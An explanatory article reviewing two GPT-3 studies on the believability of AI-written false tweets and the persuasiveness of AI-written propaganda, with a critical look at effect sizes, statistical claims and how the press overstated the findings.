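# Is AI-written disinformation as persuasive as human propaganda? Two GPT-3 studies and how they were reported

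## What would show that AI-written disinformation is as persuasive as human propaganda?

Language models are AI systems that produce text. Since about 2019, researchers have been asking whether propagandists could use them to write false or misleading material, and whether it would persuade readers as effectively as material written by people. Journalists often answer yes without qualification. Fast Company Middle East's *People believe GPT-3-created disinformation more readily than human-generated disinformation* is a typical headline. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, in which a group of scientists reviews the risks of general-purpose AI, makes the more careful claim that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments.

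Writers who make this claim regularly cite two studies. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed people tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, some written by Twitter users and the rest by GPT-3, a language model. Respondents judged whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

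*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from covert campaigns that probably served the Russian or Iranian state with articles GPT-3 wrote on the same topics. Some respondents read the campaign articles and others read GPT-3's. Respondents then said how much they agreed with each article's claim.

Both studies tested GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Goldstein's team ran its survey in December 2021 and Spitale's team ran its own in October and November 2022, so their results do not measure how persuasive current systems are.

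### GPT-3, disinformation and propaganda

OpenAI's GPT-3 continues or answers text that a user supplies, called the prompt. Researchers at Georgetown University described the technology to Breaking Defense (2021) as "autocomplete on steroids". Its output depends heavily on the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI's researchers presented GPT-3, reports that when they gave the model only the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. When they put three complete news articles before a new title and subtitle, it reliably wrote a short news article. Goldstein's team later used the same technique with propaganda articles as the examples.

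Most definitions of disinformation require that someone spread false or misleading content in order to deceive. Spitale and colleagues used a broader definition that includes unintentional falsehoods and partly false content, so they counted a tweet as false even if only one of its several statements was wrong.

Covert propaganda is persuasive content whose state backing is hidden from readers. Its claims may be false, arguable or true. Goldstein and colleagues describe several of the claims in their six articles as "either false or debatable". The two studies therefore tested overlapping kinds of material, and "AI disinformation" is a loose label for both.

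### Four things a study can measure

Suppose a foreign government wants the people of a coastal town to believe, falsely, that their new desalination plant is poisoning the tap water. A member of its staff writes a 300-word article making this claim, and GPT-3 writes another. A researcher comparing the articles could ask whether readers can tell which one a machine wrote, whether they judge the articles accurate, whether reading them changes what people think about the plant, or whether the articles spread and change beliefs or behaviour in the town itself. News stories tend to conflate these questions, even though an article can do well on one and badly on another.

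Telling AI text from human text is the easiest to test. If readers name the right author about half the time, they are guessing. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) cites a newer figure of a looser kind, from a 2025 study in which 77% of participants took text from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for human writing. (To interpret that number one also needs to know how the same people classified human texts, since anyone who answers "human" every time will miss all of the AI ones.)

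If the townspeople cannot tell the two articles apart, then GPT-3's article reads like something a person might write, but people write plenty of things that nobody believes. Readers who know that software wrote the article may still think the water is bad. Visible flaws do not always put readers off either. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* describes readers who noticed grammatical and factual errors in AI-written stories and still found the stories believable.

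Credibility is the reader's judgement that a text is accurate or trustworthy. If 60% of readers call GPT-3's article accurate and 55% call the human one accurate, GPT-3's article is more credible, but it may have persuaded no one, because those 60% may have already suspected the plant. A reader can also rate the article inaccurate and still come away slightly more uneasy about the water. Even specialists conflate credibility with persuasion. A Social Science Research Council research summary, covering 24 publications and 33,801 participants, warns of growing "persuasive risks" from AI-written misinformation. Its evidence is that readers rate such text as more accurate and credible than they used to.

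Persuasion is a change in what readers believe or agree with, so measuring it requires a comparison. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to groups that read different texts, then asks everyone the same questions. The control group, which reads no article on the topic, provides the comparison. Suppose 20% of the control group agree that the plant is poisoning the water, compared with 34% of those who read the human article and 32% of those who read GPT-3's. The human article then raised agreement by 14 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), and GPT-3's raised it by 12. That 12-point rise could also be reported as a 60% increase, which sounds more alarming. With a few hundred readers, the two-point difference between the articles could easily be luck. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large.

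To affect the town, the article still has to reach people who never signed up for a survey, hold their attention, find readers willing to pass it on, and leave a belief that lasts until the council votes on the plant's budget. Willingness to share is separate from belief. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans twenty false statements about COVID-19, ten from GPT-4 (a successor to GPT-3) and ten from humans. Respondents rated GPT-4's statements as less accurate but were about equally willing to share both kinds. The correlation between rating a statement accurate and being willing to share it was only 0.162, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Respondents were also only reporting what they would do, which may differ from what they post.

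Less evidence comes from real-world use than from surveys. The International AI Safety Report found, according to The Guardian, limited evidence that malicious actors use AI to manipulate people or that internet users share such content widely. Persuasive messages also do not necessarily reach many people. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters as well as traditional campaign methods did. The chatbots cost an estimated $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for the traditional methods, which nonetheless scaled better.

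Another difficulty is that propagandists do not always want to change minds. According to Brookings, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that spread much of the misinformation around the 2016 US election, was trying to deepen and entrench attitudes that people already had. Such a campaign could succeed without raising anyone's agreement, but a persuasion experiment would count it as a failure.

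Spitale and colleagues measured whether people could recognise AI-written tweets and whether they judged the tweets accurate. They didn't measure persuasion, so their study can't show whether AI text changes anyone's mind. Goldstein and colleagues did measure persuasion, and as a check they also asked whether readers found the articles trustworthy and well written. Neither team measured spread or effects outside the survey, so we don't know from the propaganda study whether many people would have read GPT-3's articles if Russia or Iran had published them.

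### As persuasive as which humans?

The result also depends on which human writing GPT-3 is compared with, which gets less attention. If GPT-3's article moves opinion in the town by 12 points, it is much less persuasive than an advertising copywriter's article that moves opinion by 25 points, but much more persuasive than a neighbour's that moves it by 3.

Spitale's team searched Twitter for its human tweets, which were written by random users. Outperforming those tweets is weak evidence that a model could match a professional influence campaign. The team acknowledged this limitation and suggested that later studies compare GPT-3's tweets with those of recognised public health institutions.

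A comparison with covert state propagandists is closer to the fear behind the research, which is that a government could hand its writers' work to a model. The articles that Goldstein's team collected came from real campaigns, so the comparison is realistic, but the people who wrote them were not necessarily skilled. The originals contained typos and grammatical errors, perhaps because the writers were not native speakers of English. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, a 2024 policy brief by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues with the same title as their paper, calls for future tests against expert human writers.

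Another benchmark is messages that lay people write on request. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments in which Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues used it. In late 2022 they gave 4,829 Americans short policy messages from GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5, or from lay writers, while control groups read unrelated neutral text. A tie would mean that the models write policy messages about as well as an average member of the public who has a few minutes and a brief, but it wouldn't show how they compare with a propaganda office.

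The selection of AI text can also bias a comparison. If a person discards the weak outputs and keeps the strong ones, a step known as curation, the comparison is between a human writer and a human editor using a machine. By contrast, Bashardoust and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4 to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks. Their human statements came from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, and at least the fact-checked ones had already attracted enough attention for someone to investigate them. That may explain some of the human advantage in perceived accuracy.

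### What earlier research had left open

When Spitale's and Goldstein's teams designed their experiments, the best-known measurement of how human readers judged GPT-3's writing came from its developers. Brown and colleagues took twelve world-news articles from Reuters and had GPT-3 write its own versions, which averaged 498 words. Around 80 people in the United States then judged whether a human or a machine had written each article. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A similar group reading articles from a deliberately bad model was right 88% of the time, so inattention does not explain the result. Nobody handpicked the GPT-3 articles, because a program selected them.

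This test measured whether readers could tell if a person or GPT-3 wrote an article. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the titles and made up details to fit. Its developers mention factual inaccuracies as one clue that could reveal that it wrote an article. The 52% doesn't measure whether readers believed those details.

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, tested GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had given the team early access to the model. In three experiments, they compared AI-written news with an original story, examined how partisanship affects readers' responses to such stories, and compared the credibility of text from models of different sizes. People were largely unable to tell AI text from human text, and their party loyalties affected how credible they found a story. Yet reading the stories did little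 to change their views on policy, so text that passes as human-written isn't necessarily persuasive. A stronger model than GPT-2 might have been more persuasive.

The following year Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. They tried GPT-3 on six jobs that disinformation campaigns commonly involve:

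- writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial
- developing a full story from a headline
- rewriting a news article from a different slant
- inventing new conspiracy narratives
- aiming divisive messages at particular religious or ethnic groups
- changing people's views

GPT-3 excelled at the short messages with little human help. It could easily imitate the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, though the researchers could not say how potential followers would respond. They saw it as part of a human-machine team, in which an operator writes the prompts and edits the output. They concluded that it would help people in disinformation operations without replacing all of them.

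To test whether GPT-3 could change people's views, the researchers did survey readers. After people saw five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. This is evidence that GPT-3's messages can persuade people when humans choose which ones to use. However, a doubling could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. It also doesn't show how far five messages from a human propagandist would have moved the same people. Some press coverage claimed much more than the report did, and The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected in particular to headlines about the model "duping" humans.

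Spitale and colleagues started from the developers' 52% result and the many false health claims that spread during the pandemic. They wanted to know how GPT-3's text affects people's understanding of information, so they used tweets instead of news articles and asked readers whether the content was accurate, which the developers had not done. They included true tweets as well as false ones, because a model that makes falsehoods more believable might do the same for sound health advice.

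Goldstein and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI-written propaganda with that of propaganda from actual campaigns, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Other researchers had examined whether people find AI-written news credible, whether they recognise false AI content, and whether elected officials answer AI-written letters. The team chose whole articles over tweets because a language model's output usually gets worse as it gets longer, which made the test relatively hard for GPT-3.

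## Did people believe GPT-3's false tweets more than human ones?

People believed GPT-3's false tweets slightly more often than human ones. Respondents in Spitale's survey believed about 11% of GPT-3's false tweets, compared with 8% of false tweets by Twitter users. But they also recognised many more of GPT-3's true tweets as true, so overall they judged GPT-3's tweets correctly more often. Much of the press coverage left out how small the difference for false tweets was.

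### How the survey worked

Spitale and colleagues picked eleven topics that attract false claims: climate change, vaccine safety, evolution, COVID-19, mask safety, vaccines and autism, homeopathy for cancer, the flat Earth, 5G and COVID-19, antibiotics for viral infections, and the idea that COVID-19 is just influenza. They started with fourteen but dropped three, including Bill Gates and population control, because they couldn't find enough usable tweets.

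For each topic, the researchers asked GPT-3 for ten true tweets and ten false ones, with prompts such as "Write a tweet to explain why climate change is real". They collected the human tweets with Twitter's advanced search, taking a random sample of recent posts. Spitale and Germani then separately judged whether each tweet was accurate. The team used only tweets on which the two agreed and left out debatable claims.

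The final set had 220 tweets. Each topic had five true and five false tweets by Twitter users, which the team called organic, and five true and five false tweets by GPT-3, which it called synthetic. Across all topics, there were 55 tweets of each of these four types. A program gave each tweet an invented name and username and turned it into an image resembling a screenshot.

GPT-3 did not always write what the team asked for. It wrote a false tweet for 80 of the 102 requests for one, and a true tweet for 99 of 101. When asked for a tweet linking vaccines to autism, it wrote a false one in only 3 of 10 attempts. The team suspects that GPT-3's training data contained a lot of text debunking that link. The survey still used five false GPT-3 tweets on every topic, so the team presumably generated more. Respondents never saw the failed attempts. A propagandist using GPT-3 this way would have needed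 someone to check the tweets, or would sometimes have posted accurate ones by mistake.

The team recruited respondents through Facebook ads and received 869 responses. It removed 157 that were incomplete and 15 that were finished too quickly for the person to have read the tweets, which left 697. (A caption in the published paper misprints the 15 as 615.) Most respondents lived in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States or Ireland, and most had a bachelor's degree.

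Each respondent judged the accuracy and authorship of one randomly chosen tweet per topic. The survey worked like a quiz and ended with a score. According to the preprint by Spitale and colleagues, the ad for the pilot survey asked people whether they could tell accurate information from misinformation. Respondents were therefore looking for falsehoods, which people scrolling through Twitter often aren't.

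### What respondents accepted as accurate

The team gave each type of tweet a recognition score, the share that respondents classified correctly. False tweets scored 0.92 when written by people and 0.89 when written by GPT-3 (P = 0.0032, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand). True tweets scored 0.72 when written by people and 0.84 when written by GPT-3, a gap four times as large. The table converts the published scores into the share of tweets respondents called accurate and the share they called human.

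| Type of tweet | Called accurate | Called human |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a Twitter user | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% |
| False, by a Twitter user | 8% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 60% |

Suppose someone reads 100 true and 100 false tweets from each source and answers like the average respondent. They would accept 72 true and 8 false tweets by Twitter users, and 84 true and 11 false tweets by GPT-3. That is three more false tweets accepted from GPT-3, but also twelve more true ones. These counts are calculated from the published averages. The paper's combined scores also favor GPT-3, with respondents correctly classifying 87% of its tweets and 82% of the human ones.

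So respondents were more likely to believe GPT-3's tweets, whether or not they were true. The team suggests that GPT-3's text was easier to read and understand. Respondents did judge its tweets faster, taking about 20 seconds each, compared with 26 for human tweets of similar length.

Some human tweets were probably also confusing when shown alone. One of the true tweets that respondents most often rejected opens with a sarcastic "Thanks" and describes a stepmother who died of cancer after trusting homeopathy. It reads like a reply to a conversation that respondents couldn't see. People also tend to doubt true information more than they should. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles covering more than 194,000 participants and found that people were better at rating false news as false than true news as true.

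### Two tweets about masks

The three-point gap did not appear on every topic. On six of the eleven (climate change, evolution, COVID-19, vaccines and autism, the flat Earth, and 5G), GPT-3's false tweets had the highest recognition score of the four types, so respondents identified them as false more often than human-written false tweets. The overall result comes from the other five topics. On two of those, mask safety and antibiotics, GPT-3's false tweets had the lowest score of the four types.

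The supplement to the Spitale and colleagues preprint shows the two false tweets that respondents most often took for accurate. The tweets are nearly identical, and both warn that a face mask may give people a false sense of security and keep them from taking other precautions against COVID-19. More than three-quarters of the respondents who saw these tweets called them accurate. Many readers would consider the warning debatable rather than plainly false.

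The supplement doesn't identify who wrote the two tweets, but it was probably GPT-3. They look like two answers to one prompt, and on mask safety the human false tweets had the highest recognition score while GPT-3's had the lowest. If GPT-3 did write both, they account for most of the gap. Respondents would then have judged the other 53 false GPT-3 tweets accurate about 9% of the time, compared with 8% for the human ones, assuming they saw all the tweets about equally often.

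Each respondent saw eleven tweets, fewer than three of each type on average. Altogether they made roughly 1,900 judgements per type, so a difference of three percentage points is about 60 judgements. The statistical test for the main result treats the 697 respondents as the sample. It gives good reason to think that other people would respond similarly to these tweets, and the pilot, with 277 respondents, had found the same three-point gap. But adding respondents does little to show whether another batch of GPT-3 tweets would be as believable as this one, because the sample for that question is the 55 tweets of each type.

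The team also ran an analysis that averaged over tweets instead of respondents. Human false tweets again had the highest recognition score, but the overall difference between GPT-3's tweets and human ones (87% against 82% in the main analysis) was no longer statistically significant.

### Could respondents tell who wrote the tweets?

Respondents could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones. They leaned towards answering "real person", and gave that answer for 63% of both the human and the GPT-3 tweets.

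Trying to tell AI text from human text made people less confident that they could. On average, respondents rated this ability at 2.69 out of 5 before the survey and 1.70 afterwards, before they had seen their scores. But their confidence in spotting disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49.

### How much do three percentage points matter?

Spitale and colleagues call the effect on false tweets small. They warn that in a sample this large, even small differences become highly statistically significant, so readers should consider the size of an effect as well as its P value. But they argue that small differences matter when there are very many messages, and that more capable models could widen them.

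The argument about scale is reasonable up to a point. If a million people read a false tweet, a difference of three percentage points is 30,000 people. But a propagandist could mislead just as many by showing readers eleven human-written falsehoods for every eight written by GPT-3. The survey didn't measure how many tweets an operation can produce or how many people see them, and these could easily matter more than the difference in credibility.

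The study also did not measure persuasion or include any propaganda. The team points out that respondents saw only the text of the tweets, not the account's profile picture or earlier posts, which could make a false tweet easier or harder to recognise on Twitter.

The team used the larger result, about true tweets, to propose that health authorities could have GPT-3 draft their messages and trained people check them. GPT-3 would not have been a good checker. When the team asked it to judge the tweets, it recognised only 64% of the true ones as accurate, while the respondents recognised 78%.

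### Studies with newer models

Bashardoust and colleagues tested whether the result on false tweets held for short false statements by GPT-4, and found the opposite. Their respondents rated 36.3% of GPT-4's false statements about COVID-19 as accurate, compared with 49.6% of the human ones. The researchers suggest that tweets by ordinary users contain grammatical errors that give readers a reason to doubt them, while fake news usually doesn't contain such errors. The choice of human statements may have mattered too, since fact-checkers had already picked up some of them.

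Their respondents accepted far more falsehoods from both sources than Spitale's did. They didn't know that any of the statements were false or AI-written, whereas Spitale's respondents were taking a quiz about misinformation. The two studies also used different statements, so the quiz is only one possible explanation.

For *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) surveyed people in 27 European countries. Respondents read eight headlines about the war in Ukraine, four by GPT-4 and four by humans. Half of the eight were real news and half were fake. Respondents were less likely to believe fake headlines than real ones, whether GPT-4 or a human wrote them, and differences between AI and human headlines were minimal.

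These two studies used different models, topics and formats from Spitale's, so they are not direct replications. But they make it hard to treat "people believe AI falsehoods more" as a general rule. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes GPT-3's falsehoods as only slightly more likely to fool readers than human-written ones.

The Zurich team's later work measured how readily models produce falsehoods, not whether readers believe them. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) used polite, neutral and rude prompts to ask four OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4, for false social media posts. In a 2024 preprint of this work, Vinay and colleagues report that the newer models complied more often than the older ones. GPT-3's failure to write a false tweet in about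 a fifth of attempts was therefore not a lasting obstacle.

### How the press reported the study

Some of the exaggeration started with the researchers and their university. The paper's title says that GPT-3 "(dis)informs us better than humans", and its abstract refers to "more compelling disinformation" without giving the effect size. The University of Zurich's press release, *GPT-3 Informs and Disinforms Us Better* (2023), went further and said GPT-3 had "an unsettling knack for producing highly persuasive disinformation". Respondents had rejected 89% of that disinformation, and the researchers had not measured whether it persuaded them.

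A few journalists did convey the size of the difference. MIT Technology Review reported that people were "3% less likely" to spot the AI falsehoods, which fairly describes 0.89 against 0.92. In her Verge article, *AI-generated tweets might be more convincing than real people, research finds*, Calma wrote that GPT-3's false tweets were "slightly more effective" at deceiving people and explained that respondents had judged them out of context. She also wrote that people were more likely to trust GPT-3 than other human beings, which is a little misleading, since respondents didn't know which tweets were GPT-3's and took most of them for human.

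Business Insider's *People are more likely to believe AI-generated tweets* (2023) gave no effect size. Its headline fits the averages, because respondents called GPT-3's tweets, both true and false, accurate more often than human ones. The article also reported that respondents found it easier to tell true from false among GPT-3's tweets.

Other outlets introduced errors of their own:

- Tech.co's *ChatGPT Makes Spotting Fake News Impossible for Most People* is wrong about the result, since respondents spotted nearly nine in ten of the false tweets, and about the model, which was GPT-3.
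- Fast Company Middle East reported that belief in AI disinformation was 37.5% higher. That is the relative difference between 8% and 11%. The article gives the 11% but not the 8%, so readers can't easily see that the gap is three points. It also treats average scores as shares of participants, as if 92% of people had caught the human falsehoods and the other 8% had missed them.
- CTV News' *New study confirms GPT-3 can spread disinformation online faster* turned a finding about reading into one about spread. Respondents took less time to judge GPT-3's tweets, and the paper describes this as informing and disinforming people "more efficiently in less time", which is easy to misread.
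- TheWrap's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Is Better Than Humans at Creating, Tweeting Fake News* has GPT-3 tweeting, although the team only showed its text to survey respondents.

Another widely repeated claim came from Germani, one of the researchers, who told the psychology news site PsyPost that participants often took AI-written information for human "more often than information produced by an actual person". Dolan's (2023) PsyPost article was headlined *Artificial intelligence can seem more human than actual humans on social media*, and Fox News then opened its own report with the claim. The published averages don't support the claim. Respondents judged 63% of both GPT-3's tweets and human tweets to be human-written, and the two shares are also almost identical when true and false tweets are counted separately. Germani may have had particular tweets in mind, since the supplement lists fifteen by GPT-3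 that more than three-quarters of respondents took for human. Both outlets also quoted his warning that the real-world implications were not yet fully understood.

The study appears in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Study Finds AI-Generated Disinformation More Convincing Than Human Lies*, gives no effect size, and the word "lies" in its title implies that the Twitter users were lying, when some may have been mistaken. It classifies the study as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an incident, because no harm had occurred. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for the classification, and a notice on the page warns against treating the entry as the OECD's official view.

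## Was GPT-3's propaganda as persuasive as real Russian and Iranian articles?

GPT-3's propaganda was almost as persuasive as the real articles. In Goldstein's survey, 47.4% of people who read a real propaganda article agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 24.4% of those who read nothing on the topic. With some human help for GPT-3, the gap shrank to one or two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also reported 52.7% agreement for GPT-3, higher than for the human articles, but they got that figure by picking GPT-3's best articles after seeing the results.

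### How GPT-3 came to write about drones

Goldstein and colleagues started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words, which journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns. One was about American drones. Three were about Syria: a shortage of medical supplies, a supposedly faked chemical attack, and American plans to take Syrian oil. The other two claimed that US sanctions gave Washington control over European governments and businesses, and that Saudi Arabia would help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

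To get GPT-3's version of the drone article, the team gave it three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as models of style and structure, plus one or two sentences from the original that made its main point. GPT-3 then wrote a title and an article. Its output differs each time, so the team collected three articles per topic, 18 in all. They discarded texts shorter than 686 characters or longer than 1,936 to roughly match the lengths of the human articles, but did not reject any for poor quality.

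Tom Stafford reprinted one of the resulting articles in a review of the study for his newsletter, *Reasonable People*. Its headline is "80% of US Drone Attacks Target Civilians – Report", and Stafford (2024) calls the writing grammatical but "a bit clunky". The article cites the British Bureau of Investigative Journalism for its count of 966 civilian deaths in Pakistan. It then says that drone attacks killed more than ten people a day, seven a month and four a week, which cannot all be true.

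The researchers summed up each original article in a one-sentence thesis statement. The one for the drone article was "Most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, rather than terrorists". The researchers surveyed US adults through Lucid, a survey company, and had 8,221 respondents after excluding people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes.

Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements without reading anything about them, which placed them in the control group for those topics. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those statements too. One person might therefore rate the drone claim without having read about it, while another rated it just after reading GPT-3's article. At the end, the team told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information.

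### What reading an article did

The table shows the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with the thesis statements, averaged over the six topics. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages.

| What respondents read | Agreed | Rise over control, in points | Share of the human articles' rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
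| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

GPT-3's articles had about 83% of the effect of the human-written propaganda, with no one correcting or selecting them. The pattern was much the same when the team scored agreement from 0 to 100. The effects were fairly similar across readers' party, ideology, news habits and other characteristics.

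Most of GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original on the same topic, but a few weak ones lowered the average. One of its three articles on Syrian oil and two of its three on the border wall were significantly less persuasive than the originals.

### What an editor could add

A propagandist would probably read GPT-3's articles before publishing them. To imitate this, someone on the team checked whether the title or body of each of the 18 articles made the claim in the thesis statement. Two did not, and excluding them raised agreement to 45.6%.

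Going by the published averages, agreement after reading those two articles was about 19 points lower than after reading GPT-3's others on the same topics. A typical GPT-3 article raised agreement by roughly that much, so the two probably persuaded hardly anyone. Removing them narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and the human writers from 3.9 points to 1.8, so they explain only part of it, although Goldstein and colleagues wrote in their policy brief that the gap "was due to" these articles.

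Some real operators seem to skip even this check. *AI Propaganda is Dangerously Persuasive and Could Be Used in Covert Operations* (Hanks, 2024), an article for The Debrief, describes accounts that appear to have used ChatGPT to harass the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. One replied to a post from his account with what looks like the chatbot's refusal to write the abuse.

The team also tried improving GPT-3's prompt. They edited its three example articles, as a fluent English speaker might, and replaced the passage from the original article with their own thesis statement. Without discarding any of the new output, they reached 46.4% agreement, one point below the human articles. Editing the prompt therefore helped slightly more than discarding failed outputs, and a propagandist could reuse the edited examples for other topics.

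### Why the best articles don't show that GPT-3 was better

To get the 52.7% figure, the researchers took the three articles from the edited prompts on each topic, picked the one that had produced the most agreement, and averaged the results for those six articles. Stafford thinks the result is meaningless because dropping the weaker articles after testing them is bound to raise the average. He adds that the researchers' main claims don't depend on it.

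The survey used one original article per topic and counted it however persuasive it was, so the human writers did not have this advantage. If the team had found three Russian articles about drones and kept only the most persuasive, the human score would probably have gone up too.

The winners' scores also partly reflect luck. An article can come first because it is more persuasive or because its readers happened to be more agreeable, and picking the highest score favours articles with both advantages. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that this makes a winner's measured performance too high on average, especially when there are many close competitors.

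Luck probably explains only part of the rise from 46.4% to 52.7%. Respondents read about 16,400 articles in total, so each article probably had a few hundred readers. With that many, chance would lift the best of three equally persuasive articles by around two points. The actual rise was about six points, so some of GPT-3's articles probably were more persuasive than others. This doesn't show that GPT-3 was more persuasive than the propagandists, because nobody knows how the best of three human articles would have done.

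A fair test would use three articles per topic from each source. The researchers could choose the winners using half of the respondents and score them using the other half, a method called sample splitting. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lists it among the standard remedies for this bias.

A propagandist could realistically choose articles by their results, though. In Washington Monthly's *AI Can Make You Believe Russian Propaganda* (2023), Alex Stamos, one of the researchers and a former security chief at Facebook, said political advertisers could use AI to generate 1,000 advertisements and test them on 20 or 100 different audiences. A campaign doing the same with propaganda might gain several points. The gain would come from having many drafts and a way to test them, so human drafts would benefit too, but the model has the advantage that its drafts cost very little.

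### Does "not significantly different" mean equal?

After removing the two failed articles, the researchers wrote that GPT-3 "was as persuasive as the original propaganda". They based this on the remaining difference of 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant. They made the same claim for the edited prompts, where the difference was one point.

A non-significant difference may be zero, or it may be real but too small for the survey to detect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, points out that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence of a difference, but never evidence that there is none.

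The survey's 3.9-point gap was significant, but the 1.8-point gap that remained after the failed GPT-3 articles were removed was not. The margin of error was therefore probably somewhere between the two. If it was at least 1.8 points either way, the human articles could still have been 3.6 points ahead after the removal, or GPT-3 could have been level. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. Researchers decide how large a difference would matter, say three points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

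*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, including Goldstein's, with 17,422 participants in total. This gives a more precise answer to the broader question of whether language models are as persuasive as humans. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with a plausible range from 0.05 in the humans' favour to 0.09 in the models'. A large average difference is therefore unlikely. But results varied a lot between studies, and the earliest, from 2021 and 2022, slightly favoured humans, as Goldstein's did.

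A gap of one or two points would matter little to a propagandist compared with the cost of hiring writers. GPT-3's propaganda is therefore a practical worry even if it is only nearly as persuasive as the real articles, and there is better evidence for that than for equal persuasiveness.

### Did the articles really change people's minds?

Stafford gives the study a "gold star" for rigour. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, recorded where they departed from it, and shared their articles, data and code. He is 90% sure that he would get the same numbers if he repeated the survey, but he has doubts about how to interpret them.

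Respondents read an article claiming that most drone strikes target civilians, then said whether they agreed with that claim. Someone with no strong opinion might reasonably say yes, having just been told so. Stafford also points out that online respondents have little at stake. Nobody asked them to bet on the claim or checked whether it changed their vote. And because the survey measured agreement right after reading, it can't show whether anyone still believed the claim a week later or acted on it.

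These are good reasons to doubt that propaganda would shift 23 readers in 100 outside a survey, but they apply to the Russian and Iranian articles as much as to GPT-3's. Respondents answered the same questions, with the same low stakes, whichever kind of article they read, so GPT-3's articles still came close to the human-written ones on this measure.

The 83% is less certain than the gap of about four points. If 10 points of each rise came from people who went along with what they had just read without being persuaded, the human articles would have persuaded 13 readers in 100 and GPT-3's would have persuaded 9. The gap would still be about four points, but GPT-3's effect would be only about 70% as large as that of the human articles.

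The researchers acknowledged that their method may have favored GPT-3. Some of the original articles made several points, so the team had to decide which one the propagandist most wanted readers to accept. They gave GPT-3 the passage containing that point, then asked readers about the same point. The edited prompts included the exact sentence that respondents later rated. An original article might have convinced readers of a different point that the survey didn't ask about.

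The team also asked people whether each article seemed trustworthy, whether it aimed to report facts or push a viewpoint, whether it was well written, and whether its author was a native English speaker. GPT-3 did at least as well as the human writers on all four questions, so its articles are unlikely to have been poor texts that scored well just by repeating the right sentence. But the team didn't measure what else the originals persuaded people of, so the comparison may still favor GPT-3 somewhat.

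The researchers concede that the originals also set a low standard. Only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy, and 52.4% thought they were well written. More readers agreed with the originals' claims than trusted the articles, which fits Stafford's suspicion that some of the agreement was shallow. Some of the readers who agreed already held the view before reading.

### Are the results a lower bound?

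Goldstein and colleagues argue that their estimates may be a lower bound on how persuasive language models can be relative to human propagandists. Models were improving quickly, and GPT-4 had already overtaken GPT-3 on related tasks by the time the paper came out. Respondents also read only one article per topic, while a real campaign could use AI to publish many articles making the same claim in different words. That might persuade more people and would make the campaign harder to detect. Propagandists could also spend the money they saved by using AI on fake accounts and websites.

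The point about better models is strong, since nobody planning a campaign today would choose GPT-3. The point about volume is weaker as an argument about persuasiveness, because human writers can also repeat a claim in many articles, though at a higher cost, and the survey didn't test how much each additional article adds.

Other features of the study, however, may have made the articles seem more persuasive than they would be in the real world. Participants had to read them, and a propaganda website can't make anyone do that. People may also have been unusually easy to persuade on these topics. In *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Goldstein said that people may know little about foreign policy and may not have made up their minds. He expected AI propaganda to change opinions less on questions such as which of two parties to vote for. His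 co-author Michael Tomz replied, in effect, that small shifts can still decide a close election.

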